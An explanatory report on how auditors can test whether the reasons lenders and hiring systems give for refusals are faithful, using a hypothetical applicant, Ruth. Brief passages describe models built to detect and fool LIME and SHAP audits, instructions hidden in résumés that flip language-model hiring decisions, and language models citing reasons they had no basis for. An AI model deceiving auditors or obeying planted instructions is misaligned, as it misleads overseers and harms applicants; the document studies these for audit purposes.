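The reference data are easy to overlook. If Larkfield compares Ruth with 1,000 real applicants, it has to keep their data for as long as it may need to reproduce her letter, because deleting one applicant's data could slightly change her reasons. Larkfield could instead use a fixed set of artificial or averaged profiles that do not identify anyone. It would have to use these profiles from the start, because reasons computed later with a different set would not test the letter Ruth received.

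### When the supplier holds the records

The logging duties in the AI Act cover only logs under the organisation's control. Suppose the provider runs the model on its own servers, and Larkfield sends it applications and receives a score and four reason codes for each. The provider holds the model and the SHAP settings, and Larkfield holds the letters, so neither can reproduce Ruth's letter on its own, even if both keep every log they have.

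The Netherlands Court of Audit examined algorithms that ministries had outsourced. The ministries assumed that their suppliers met the relevant standards, but had no documents to prove it and referred the auditors to the suppliers. The audit office recommends putting all arrangements on liability into the contract and suggests its audit framework as a source of requirements.

For explanations, the contract should require the supplier to:

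- send a complete log entry with every decision;
- announce each new version, and keep old ones in working order for as long as Larkfield keeps its logs;
- let Larkfield's auditors inspect the records and rerun cases;
- impose the same terms on subcontractors, and hand over the records when the contract ends.

If a supplier withholds its model to protect trade secrets, it can rerun the cases on its own premises while the auditor chooses the inputs and watches. If the supplier refuses even that, the auditor should report that the reasons could not be verified, even if the supplier has vouched for them in a letter.

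### Which evidence is strongest

The table applies the ranking of evidence from US financial audits to Ruth's letter, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement | What an employee believes happened | The employee may misremember or want to avoid blame |
| Policy document or organisation chart | What Larkfield intended to happen | Staff may not have followed it |
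| Report or screenshot from Larkfield | What Larkfield chose to show | It may leave out awkward cases |
| Extract that the auditor took from the system | What the system recorded about Ruth | The record may be false, incomplete or altered |
| Auditor's own recomputation | Whether the recorded inputs, model and method produce the reasons in the letter | The inputs may be untrue, or the method unfaithful to the model |

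A policy document can help an auditor test how a control is designed, but not whether it works in practice. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* makes this point about human oversight, where teams often produce an organisation chart and assume that is enough. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name and authority, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

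The auditor has to test the log before relying on it. The auditor can compare the number of entries with the number of refusals in the lending accounts. If there are 40,000 refusals but 39,600 entries, somebody has to account for the missing 400. The auditor can also check who is able to edit the entries. When Larkfield creates an entry, it can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the entry's contents, and store the code where the lending team can't change it. If someone later edits the entry, recomputing the checksum will give a different code. This reveals tampering, but it doesn't reveal an entry that was wrong from the start.

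### What changes with language models

Suppose Larkfield uses a language model to answer applicants' questions about their letters, and Ruth asks which card the letter means. The model searches Larkfield's help pages, looks up her credit file and writes a reply. For an auditor to reconstruct this, the log must contain the whole prompt, including the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions from Larkfield. It must also contain the text of the pages the model retrieved, since the pages may have changed, and each tool call (a request to other software, here the credit file lookup) and its result. The log must also include the exact model version, the sampling settings that control how the model picks words, the reply, and any edits made before Ruth saw it.

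Even with all these records, the model may write something different the next time it runs. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) points out that random word selection makes the output of generative models unpredictable. Recording a random seed helps if the supplier supports one. Setting the randomness to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, also helps but may not be enough.

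One reason is that a computer's rounding can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 if you add 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, but 0.6 if you add 0.2 and 0.3 first. A busy server may group requests differently each time and so do its sums in a different order. When two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version of the model that answered Ruth.

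For a language model, the auditor should therefore treat the stored reply as the main evidence and compare it with the credit file and the reasons in the log. Rerunning the question still helps estimate how often the system goes wrong. If 4 out of 100 new replies name the wrong card, Larkfield has a fault to fix, but the auditor needs the original text to check whether Ruth's reply named the wrong card. Larkfield can limit the problem by using software it can rerun exactly to calculate the score and choose the reasons, and using the language model only for the wording.

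## How can an auditor test whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

Recomputing Ruth Hale's reasons shows only that her letter matches Larkfield's explanation software. The auditor has to experiment on the model to find out whether the software describes it correctly. US examiners have found several lenders that had not validated the reasons they gave. Suppose the auditor has full access and can run the exact version of the model that scored Ruth, with any inputs and as often as necessary.

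Even then, the auditor needs a definite claim to test. "Card balances" in Ruth's letter could mean that her balances raised her risk more than anything else did, or that she would have got the loan with lower balances. Either could be true without the other. It could also mean that balances were her weakest point compared with other people, in which case the auditor has to ask which people.

### Compared with whom?

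Take an applicant whose lender uses a points-based scorecard, where more points are better.

| Factor | Applicant | Average | Maximum | Shortfall from average | Shortfall from maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (share of card limits in use) | 20 | 35 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Recent enquiries by lenders | 15 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 |

The main reason for the low score is card utilisation when measured against the average, but length of history when measured against the maximum. Both calculations are correct, so repeating them cannot settle which reason the letter should list first. The auditor has to ask which comparison the law or the letter implies.

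US law gives a partial answer. Both example methods in the commentary on Regulation B use an average as the comparison, not the maximum. But the commentary does not require any single method, as Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, so a lender that uses the maximum is not automatically in breach. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the "key factors" behind a credit score must appear in order of importance, "based on their effect on the credit score", according to a CFPB circular that the agency later withdrew. That wording does not specify which comparison to use either. The circular also quotes the commentary's warning that disclosing key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal, so a lender cannot rely on a credit agency's list.

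Measuring shortfalls from the maximum has a practical drawback here. Applicants with an average history or worse get 20 points or fewer for its length, so they fall at least 40 points short on that factor. Nobody can fall more than 40 short on utilisation or 25 on enquiries, so length of history would come first, or tie for first, in all of these applicants' letters. The order of the reasons would depend more on how the designers distributed the points than on anything the applicant had done.

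A comparison with the maximum would suit a letter that told people where they had the most points to gain, while "compared with other applicants" would imply the average. Many letters only name the factors, so their wording doesn't show which comparison is right. The auditor should then look for a written justification that predates the letters, and rerun the sample with the other plausible comparison to see how many letters would change.

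*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* stresses that contributions add up even when the reference is badly chosen, so a correct sum doesn't help in choosing the reference. The paper also warns that the contribution of a group of inputs generally differs from the sum of its members' contributions. Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk only if an applicant has high utilisation, a high balance and a short history all at once. If the lender calculates contributions input by input, each gets 2 points, and adding the two card-related inputs gives card use 4. If the lender groups those two inputs first, card use and history get 3 each. If a missed payment contributes 3.5 points, the top reason is card use under the first method and the missed payment under the second.

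### Changing the named factors

The most direct test is to change the factors named in the letter and see whether the score changes. The auditor replaces Ruth's card balances, missed payment, time in the job and recent credit applications with the average applicant's values, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If her recorded contributions add up, her risk should fall from 31% to 9%. The auditor then does the same with random sets of four factors that weren't in the letter. If changing the named factors lowers the risk far more than changing the random sets does, the named factors are inputs that the model relied on. If changing the named factors lowers the risk only to 28%, something is wrong with either the letter or the test.

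The test itself may be at fault, because factors can interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk, measured in log-odds (a rescaled probability), but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, split the 4 equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4. An auditor who replaced one factor at a time would fail this letter, even though the software's calculations were correct. The failure still matters to the applicant, because the letter gives them no reason to check the utilisation figure, which might be wrong.

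Testing single factors can also make a real reason look irrelevant. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. The auditor should therefore replace factors one at a time, in pairs and all together.

The result also depends on what replaces a factor. Setting Ruth's time in the job to zero would not remove the factor, because zero months is worse than her actual figure. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that the replacement had a large effect in image classifiers that look for defects in semiconductor wafers. They deleted the parts of each image that an explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence, on a scale where lower is better. When they filled the gaps with zeros,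 one pairing of model and explanation method scored 0.211, while the other three scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used blurring instead, the order reversed. Credit data are not images, but an auditor still has to choose a replacement, and so should try at least two values and report the result for each.

Some replacements create applicants who could not exist, such as one with no card balance who is using 95% of her limit. The training data included no one like that, so the model's response is poor evidence about Ruth's case. Replacing related inputs together prevents the most unrealistic combinations. Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, ROAR, which retrains the model without the factor. However, the retrained model is not the one that refused Ruth, and it can make up for the missing factor by relying more on related inputs.

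### Checking what would have reversed the decision

Suppose Larkfield tells Ruth that it would have approved her with card balances $3,000 lower and no missed payment. To test this counterfactual, the auditor makes both changes, updates any input calculated from them, such as utilisation, and reruns the model with the original cut-off. If the risk comes out at 18%, the claim is true of the model. The auditor should also try smaller reductions in the balances. If $2,000 would have been enough, Larkfield is telling Ruth to pay off more than she needs to.

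A pass is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show why the model refused Ruth. Her income lowered her risk by 3 points compared with the average applicant's. If she earned twice as much, her risk might fall to 19%, so Larkfield could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan. But Larkfield would be wrong to list income among the factors that raised her risk above the average.

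Conversely, a true reason can be useless as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates language-model explanations for denied requests, including applications for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It rates separately whether the stated reasons are true of the case under the policy and whether the request would succeed if the person changed the named facts and nothing else. Suppose a student doesn't qualify because she is enrolled at least half-time and meets no exemption, and her income is also too high. An explanation that mentions only her studies would be true, but the agency would refuse her again even if she left college.

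An auditor can find such cases by listing every set of facts that is enough for a refusal on its own, then checking which sets the explanation leaves out.

### Repeating the explanation

Reasons that change for no good cause are hard to trust. To test for this, the auditor can rerun the same file with new random seeds, or change the inputs by amounts too small to matter, such as $10 of income. A new main reason is more worrying than a new fourth reason, so the auditor should count changes to each separately. An applicant's fourth and fifth factors may well swap places if they contribute 2.6 and 2.5 points.

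Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran the second kind of test on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. They added slight noise to each case ten times and scored how stable the explanation was, with 1 meaning no change. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. For XGBoost, another tree-based model, SHAP scored 0.978 and LIME 0.658. But for a neural network, LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.738 against 0.694. A lender therefore can't infer from its choice of method that its explanations are stable, and has to test the method on its own model.

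A small change in an applicant's data should sometimes change the stated reasons. If a model treats 24 months in a job as a threshold, moving an applicant from 23 months to 24 may lower her risk score by several points, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The auditor should therefore record the score alongside the reasons. If the reasons change but the score barely moves, the explanation method is the more likely cause.

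A method can also pass this test without being faithful. Software that gave everyone "length of history" as the main reason would be perfectly stable, and so would software that gave no reasons at all. Something close to this happened in the Madagascar study, where SHAP gave every input a contribution of zero for some cases that XGBoost predicted with near certainty. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each value so they could calculate the stability score. If SHAP also gives only zeros for the noisy copies, the calculation compares identical sets of values and gives a perfect score.

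### Comparing explanation methods

An auditor can also check whether a second explanation method gives the same reasons. It often doesn't. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top factors differed, came in a different order, or pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

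Krishna and colleagues devised ways to measure these complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that are also in the same position. Suppose SHAP ranks Ruth's factors as card balances, missed payment, time in the job and recent applications, while LIME ranks them as card balances, time in the job, missed payment and length of history. They share three factors out of four, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only card balances are in the same position, so rank agreement is 0.25.

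The researchers then compared six methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples were small, and the study didn't measure how often each method was wrong, but it did show that professionals had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

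*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed making agreement between explanation methods a training objective, so that developers could control how much the methods disagree about a model. This may produce models that are easier to explain. It also weakens agreement as evidence for an auditor, since two methods may agree only because the developers trained the model to make them agree.

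Different explanation methods can also be wrong at the same time. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can build a model that fools both LIME and SHAP. Both methods probe a model with artificial cases, and the developer can make the model detect those cases and treat them differently from real ones. An auditor who suspects this should compare the scores of real applicants who differ mainly in the factor in question.

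LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being faulty, because LIME reports the slopes of a simple formula, while SHAP reports shares of a difference. The auditor has to work out which of them matches the claim in the letter.

### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

Measures of faithfulness conflict too, so even a good one doesn't settle which explanation to believe. Shanklin and colleagues show this with three published criteria. *Infidelity* measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the score when the inputs are altered. *Sufficiency* is how much the score drops when only the named inputs remain. *Comprehensiveness* is how much it drops without them.

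They apply all three to an invented model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign importance values to the inputs, and the two inputs with the highest values count as that explanation's named reasons.

| Inputs the explanation names | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
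|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three explanations comes out best on one criterion. The third looks absurd if you remove inputs one at a time, because inputs 3 and 4 then rank as the two least important. But removing both lowers the score by 19, because the model needs at least one of them. An organisation that could choose its criterion after seeing these results could defend any of the three explanations.

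The criteria conflict because each builds in choices about what the explanation claims, which altered cases to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in terms of these choices. They argue that all eight use the model's actual behaviour as their standard, but that the general idea of faithfulness leaves the choices open. On this view, the right choices depend on how the explanation is used, including the form it takes, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves, so refining the existing criteria will not produce one correct measure.

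They try this out on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the refused applicant with an approved profile, and names the factors with the largest Shapley shares. The bank's illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line. Such a profile suits a notice, which explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them and is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. It also matches one of the commentary's examples, which uses people who only just passed. By the same reasoning, the best comparison for the scorecard above would be the average among applicants who just passed. The commentary's other example supports the average among all applicants, and the maximum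 has the least support.

Splitting a joint effect between two factors avoids counting it twice, but naming the factor whose correction would help most is better for catching errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which approach to use. Their argument rests on legal texts and constructed examples, so it doesn't show how many real notices would change. It still gives auditors a sensible procedure in which they write down the claim, the comparisons and the method of combining results before running any test. If a letter then meets one defensible criterion but fails another, the report should give both results.

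### Averaging the tests into a trust score

Ralinirina and colleagues instead propose combining stability and faithfulness in a single Trust Score, which by default is the average of the two. The stability half is the measure described earlier. For the other half, which they call fidelity, they replace the top factors with average values and calculate

fidelity = 1 − (change in the model's output ÷ original output).

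The paper's fidelity formula gives high scores to explanations that name factors with little effect on the prediction, yet the paper interprets a value near 1 as a sign that replacing the top factors noticeably shifts the prediction. If replacing the named factors cuts the output from 0.8 to 0.2, fidelity is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. If the named factors are irrelevant and the output stays at 0.8, fidelity is 1.

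This affects the paper's results. On the neural network, replacing LIME's top three factors gave a fidelity of 0.984, which the paper takes as evidence that those factors were important. By the formula, that score means replacing them changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%, so they mattered about ten times as much. Yet LIME received the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729.

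Even with a corrected formula, the average would not be a useful pass mark. An explanation with perfect stability and a fidelity of 0.4 would score 0.7, the same as one with 0.7 for both, even though the first might give the same false reasons every time. The paper acknowledges that a single number loses nuance and that choosing the weights takes judgement. Its test covered only 30 cases, from a dataset of 253 in which one of the four categories had three examples.

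However, the XGBoost model that produced the study's blank explanations was almost perfect at telling the categories apart. A lender therefore can't cite its model's accuracy as evidence that its reasons are right.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model that rejects an application can also write a fluent explanation, but it produces both by predicting text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation gives the real reasons for the decision. If the model writes the explanation after the decision, it can give whatever reasons usually accompany a rejection. Reasons written before the decision may influence it, but so can parts of the prompt that the model leaves out of its explanation.

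The auditor's task is easier if a language model only puts into words what other software has calculated. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* checks such texts against the SHAP results. In one example, an applicant reads that the model estimated a 70% risk against a limit of 25%, and that the strongest factor was the loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The check found 100% accuracy for the values, directions and ranking. The wording is therefore faithful to SHAP, and the auditor can use the earlier tests to check whether SHAP is faithful to the credit model.

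If the language model makes the decision itself, there is no calculated list to compare with its reasons. The auditor can start by checking that each reason refers to information the model had. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real mortgage applications to test language models as underwriters, placing the same application in a mostly minority or a mostly White neighbourhood. A model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for refusal, although the prompt contained no credit information. In Georgia, it did so 52.6% of the time for the versions in Black neighbourhoods and 45.9% for those in White ones. The gap suggests that the neighbourhood influenced the stated reasons, but even the lower rate is alarming because the model had no basis for citing credit history at all.

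Reasons that refer to real information need a further test. The auditor changes the fact cited in the explanation and runs the decision again, then repeats this with facts that weren't cited. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, provide evidence of what this can reveal in hiring. They created 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, including jobs in software, law and medicine. Each job had a baseline résumé and 14 variants that either lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra ones. Four language models evaluated each résumé 20 times, producing 16,800 evaluations.

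One model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If it had cited those qualifications as its reason for shortlisting the baseline candidate, that explanation would have sounded sensible but failed the test. When the researchers asked for a checklist instead, the models' detection rates for missing requirements ranged from 26% to 87%. An employer that sends candidates such a checklist could be misinforming them about their own résumés.

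In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues tried to manipulate the decisions through unauthorised requests from staff and instructions hidden in résumés. They examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and all 93 justifications had a new problem, such as a requirement marked as met without evidence in the résumé. Among the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same, 8 justifications had a new problem.

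The 93 out of 93 result is not very surprising. The résumé and the hiring rule hadn't changed, so a model that reversed its decision could hardly give reasons consistent with both. The other eight cases are more useful to an auditor, because anyone checking only whether the attack changed the decision would have missed them.

Roy and colleagues say they tested observable consistency, meaning whether the reasons fit the résumé, the rules and the decision. They did not establish whether the reasons reflect the model's internal computation. This matters because they also found that the order of the résumés affected the models' choices. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two chose it less than half the time if it came first. A candidate who lost because of that order might receive a rejection that accurately described a gap in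 her résumé. The explanation would pass every consistency check, but swapping the two résumés would reveal that the order had decided the result.

### Using models that people can read

The need for this testing is a reason to use models that require less of it. A scorecard or short decision tree needs no separate explanation method that might misdescribe it, and an auditor can work out by hand whether different inputs would have reversed a refusal. If the affected person has a right to understand a decision, it seems odd to use an opaque model and then spend money checking whether its explanations are true.

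The usual objection to simpler models is that complex ones are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note of deep neural networks. A lender that switched to a simpler model might refuse more people who would have repaid, and explaining the refusals clearly would do little to help them. Readable models can also give false confidence. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at spotting and correcting mistakes.

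The argument about accuracy is much stronger if the lender has measured the difference. Larkfield's provider could build both kinds of model from the same past loans and compare them on later ones. If the complex model made only 20 fewer mistakes in 40,000 decisions, the extra risk of false reasons would be hard to justify. If it made 2,000 fewer, many applicants might reasonably prefer it, provided that Larkfield also paid for the tests. An auditor should ask to see that comparison before accepting that the lender needs a model nobody can read.

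## How much can an auditor establish without seeing inside the model?

The tests in the previous section require the auditor to run the lender's model at will, which few outsiders can do. Even Larkfield may be able to submit applications to its provider's model but not look inside it. For the most advanced AI systems, Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders can often only send queries, and that even this depends on the developer's consent.

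### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms for an auditor's access that are now common. With *black-box* access, an auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. *White-box* access covers the whole system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and *grey-box* access covers part of it. *Outside-the-box* access means access to code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor of explanations may have less than black-box access, and hold only a set of decisions and explanations that the organisation has already issued.

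| What the auditor has | Who is often in this position | Faults the auditor could find at Larkfield | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations already issued | Applicants who pool their letters, campaign groups | A reason that contradicts the applicant's file; different reasons for identical applicants | Whether a plausible reason was the real one |
| The ability to submit queries | Researchers with test access, a lender using another firm's model | A promised change that does not reverse the refusal; a named factor that has no effect | Whether real applicants get the same model; faults in cases nobody tried |
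| The model itself | The provider, an auditor with strong contractual rights | Inputs that affect the score but never appear in letters; reasons computed with the wrong version | Why the designers chose the baseline; what staff did after the score |
| The model, documents and staff | The provider's internal auditors, a regulator using its full powers | A baseline chosen for no recorded reason; a known fault that nobody corrected | Errors in credit files that came from elsewhere |

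An auditor may have access to documents and staff but not to the model, as when a regulator interviews the designers but never runs their software. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore classifies investigators by what they can access rather than by their job. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights. An outside regulator called in after an incident typically starts with inputs and outputs, and needs the model owner's cooperation to get more.

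### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can show that a fault exists but not that there are none, and the result depends on which inputs the auditor thought to try. Queries also don't show which part of a system caused a fault. An outsider who gets a wrong reason from Larkfield can't tell whether it came from the explanation software or the table of phrases.

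Casper and colleagues object specifically to explanation methods that rely on queries alone, because these often fail to identify which inputs caused an output. With white-box access, an auditor can measure directly how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and can look for concepts that the model represents internally. They acknowledge that the tools for finding such concepts are imperfect. Much of their evidence comes from large language and image models, which accept far more possible inputs than a credit model with 30 fields.

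*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues instead that an informative audit requires at least query access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model, and poses less risk to the owner than more extensive access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than query access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much an auditor can establish without seeing inside the model. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each one's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. For one task, estimating the gap between two groups' average results, more queries and a larger auditing network helped most. Seeing inside the model helped little, because the averages can be estimated from the outputs.

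Another task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score or the model's internal layers helped, but going beyond about 100 queries per model added little. This task is more relevant to explanations, because an auditor who submits Ruth's file needs to know that the answer is about Ruth. The models were small, artificial classifiers with five inputs, and the researchers chose the substituted responses to be hard to spot, so the exact figures won't carry over to a lender. But more queries can't make up for every kind of missing access.

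Seeing inside the model has limits too. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by language models. Those with access to the model's internals scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but averaged 0.67 on new types.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) separates three questions that an outsider might try to answer about a language model's explanation by querying the model. In tests on models that had been tampered with, queries gave a strong signal of whether the explanation was grounded in the input and a partial signal of whether the text it cited supported the decision. Whether that text caused the decision remained an open problem.

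### What an honest provider makes possible

An auditor can learn a lot from queries if the provider answers truthfully. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular input, such as postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and see whether the result changes. If it changes for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

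An auditor can find out which inputs a model ignores from a single query for a counterfactual explanation, provided that the model adds up weighted inputs and the provider returns the smallest change that reverses the decision. Suppose the risk score is 3 × card use − 4 × income + 0 × postcode, with all three on comparable scales. The smallest change that leads to approval lowers card use by 3 units for every 4 units that it raises income, and leaves postcode unchanged. An input is missing from the smallest change only if its weight is zero, so the auditor can conclude that the model ignores postcode.

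This doesn't extend to every model or explanation. For a decision tree that returns the path it followed, the number of queries the auditor needs can grow with the number of branching points. If the explanation is a rule covering similar applicants who get the same result, the auditor may in the worst case learn no more from it than from the decision.

The conclusion also depends on the organisation's honesty, because an organisation can make unacceptable explanations look acceptable. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an outsider could tell that a provider had passed over the explanation its own criterion ranked highest. In one example, an auditor with the full stated procedure found no violations of the criterion in the first 10 cases but 8 in the first 100. When the auditor lacked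 some of the settings, ordinary variation between runs could hide the cherry-picking. When the auditor had only the explanations, detection was infeasible in almost all realistic conditions.

### How many decisions would a group of applicants need?

Suppose a consumer group collects 1,000 of a lender's decisions, each with an explanation, but can't query the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the group's chances of checking the explanations depend mainly on how many people each explanation covers.

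A local explanation can be defined as a simple rule together with the region where the rule is supposed to hold. One example is "the model refuses applicants who use over 90% of their card limits and have been in their job for less than a year". The region contains everyone who meets both conditions. LIME also roughly fits this definition, but it gives a simple formula instead of a single outcome.

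The *local error* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the model approves 15 of every 100 applicants who meet both conditions, the error is 15%. The auditor sets a limit, γ, and estimates the share of explanations whose error reaches it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this share the *explainability loss*:

explainability loss = P(local error ≥ γ).

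They chose this over the average error because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

*Locality*, written λ, is the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. To check an explanation, the auditor has to find other people in the sample who fall within its region. If every explanation covers a share λ, a sample of n people contains (n − 1) × λ others on average:

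- If λ is one in five, 999 × 0.2 ≈ 200 people.
- If λ is one in 10,000, 999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.1 people.

If an auditor can check an explanation against 200 people, a 15% error rate would produce about 30 exceptions. When there are only 0.1 comparable people per explanation on average, about 90% of the explanations have nobody to check them against. The group would need 2 million decisions to get an average of 200 comparisons per explanation.

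#### Why pooling doesn't solve it

At an average of 0.1 comparisons each, the 1,000 explanations provide about 100 comparisons in total. Pooling these can give the auditor an average error rate, but not the share of explanations that fail. Suppose each of one lender's explanations is wrong for 10% of the people it covers, while at another lender half are perfect and half are wrong for 20%. If the limit is 15%, none of the first lender's explanations fail and half of the second lender's do. With one comparison per explanation, the auditor finds exceptions 10% of the time at both.

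With two comparisons per explanation, an auditor could start to tell the lenders apart, because both comparisons would be exceptions 1% of the time at the first lender and 2% of the time at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder cases in which an auditor learns nothing even from several comparisons per explanation. They use these cases to prove that the number of decisions an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few decisions, every auditing method has some combination of model and explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

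They also describe a method that works when regions are large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions, where ε₁ is the leeway around the limit, as a fraction of it, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the final share. Suppose the limit is 10%, the auditor accepts some blurring between 5% and 15% (ε₁ = 0.5), and the final share may be off by 10 percentage points (ε₂ = 0.1). The formula gives about 2,100 if each explanation covers one person in five, and about 4 million if it covers one in 10,000. These are orders of magnitude, not sample sizes to copy into an audit plan.

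#### What the result assumes

The proof applies to yes-or-no decisions with at least one input that varies continuously, such as exact income. It is a worst-case result, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check. The proof doesn't cover explanations based on Shapley values, including SHAP, because they don't define a region. It therefore doesn't apply directly to Larkfield's letters, although a letter that names four factors and no region gives an outsider even less to test.

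The cases must also be a random sample of everyone the model decides about. A group that collects only refusal letters doesn't have one. If an explanation says the model refuses everyone who fits a certain description, the exceptions are people who fit it and were approved. They don't get refusal letters, so the group would find no exceptions even if the explanation were badly wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing the audit as necessary for trusting explanations, but not sufficient.

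The region an explanation covers can become tiny as the number of inputs grows. In one artificial example, the best straight-line explanation for certain cases either was wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covered or covered at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, that limit is one person in 19,683. The problem may be less severe in real credit data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that rules for data with few inputs can be both useful and auditable.

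In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) support the negative result with a more general one about learning the average outcome among each person's neighbours. If a rule predicts refusal for everyone in a region, the share refused there is the rule's accuracy, so their results apply directly to such rules. One of the two quantities that determine the sample size needed is the largest number of people who are outside one another's neighbourhoods and each have a neighbour with the opposite result. If applicants fall into separate groups, each with some approvals and some refusals, this quantity equals the number of groups, whether that is five or 10,000.

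They also prove that the task can be hard for someone who already knows the model, because the averages depend on how many applicants of each kind there are. An auditor who is given the model should therefore also ask for data on real applicants.

### Giving access without giving away the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the audit needs a third party with more access, but they don't specify what kind of access. Query access would at least remove the shortage of comparisons. The auditor could invent 200 applicants who meet both conditions in the rule and see how many the model refuses, instead of waiting for real applicants who meet them. The invented applicants would have to resemble real ones.

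Model owners resist giving auditors access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run their own tests on the model but can't copy it. Auditors could also develop the tests on a mock model and mock data, then have them run on the real ones. For fuller access, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities.

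When a model is expensive to run, its owner can run most of the evaluations and let the auditor verify the results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the parties publicly select one sample and the owner evaluates the model on all of it. Each later auditor can then check the owner's statistics with roughly the square root of that number of evaluations, or on the order of 100 for a sample of 10,000 cases. This would suit a claim about the overall error rate of Larkfield's letters, but it would not verify Ruth's letter.

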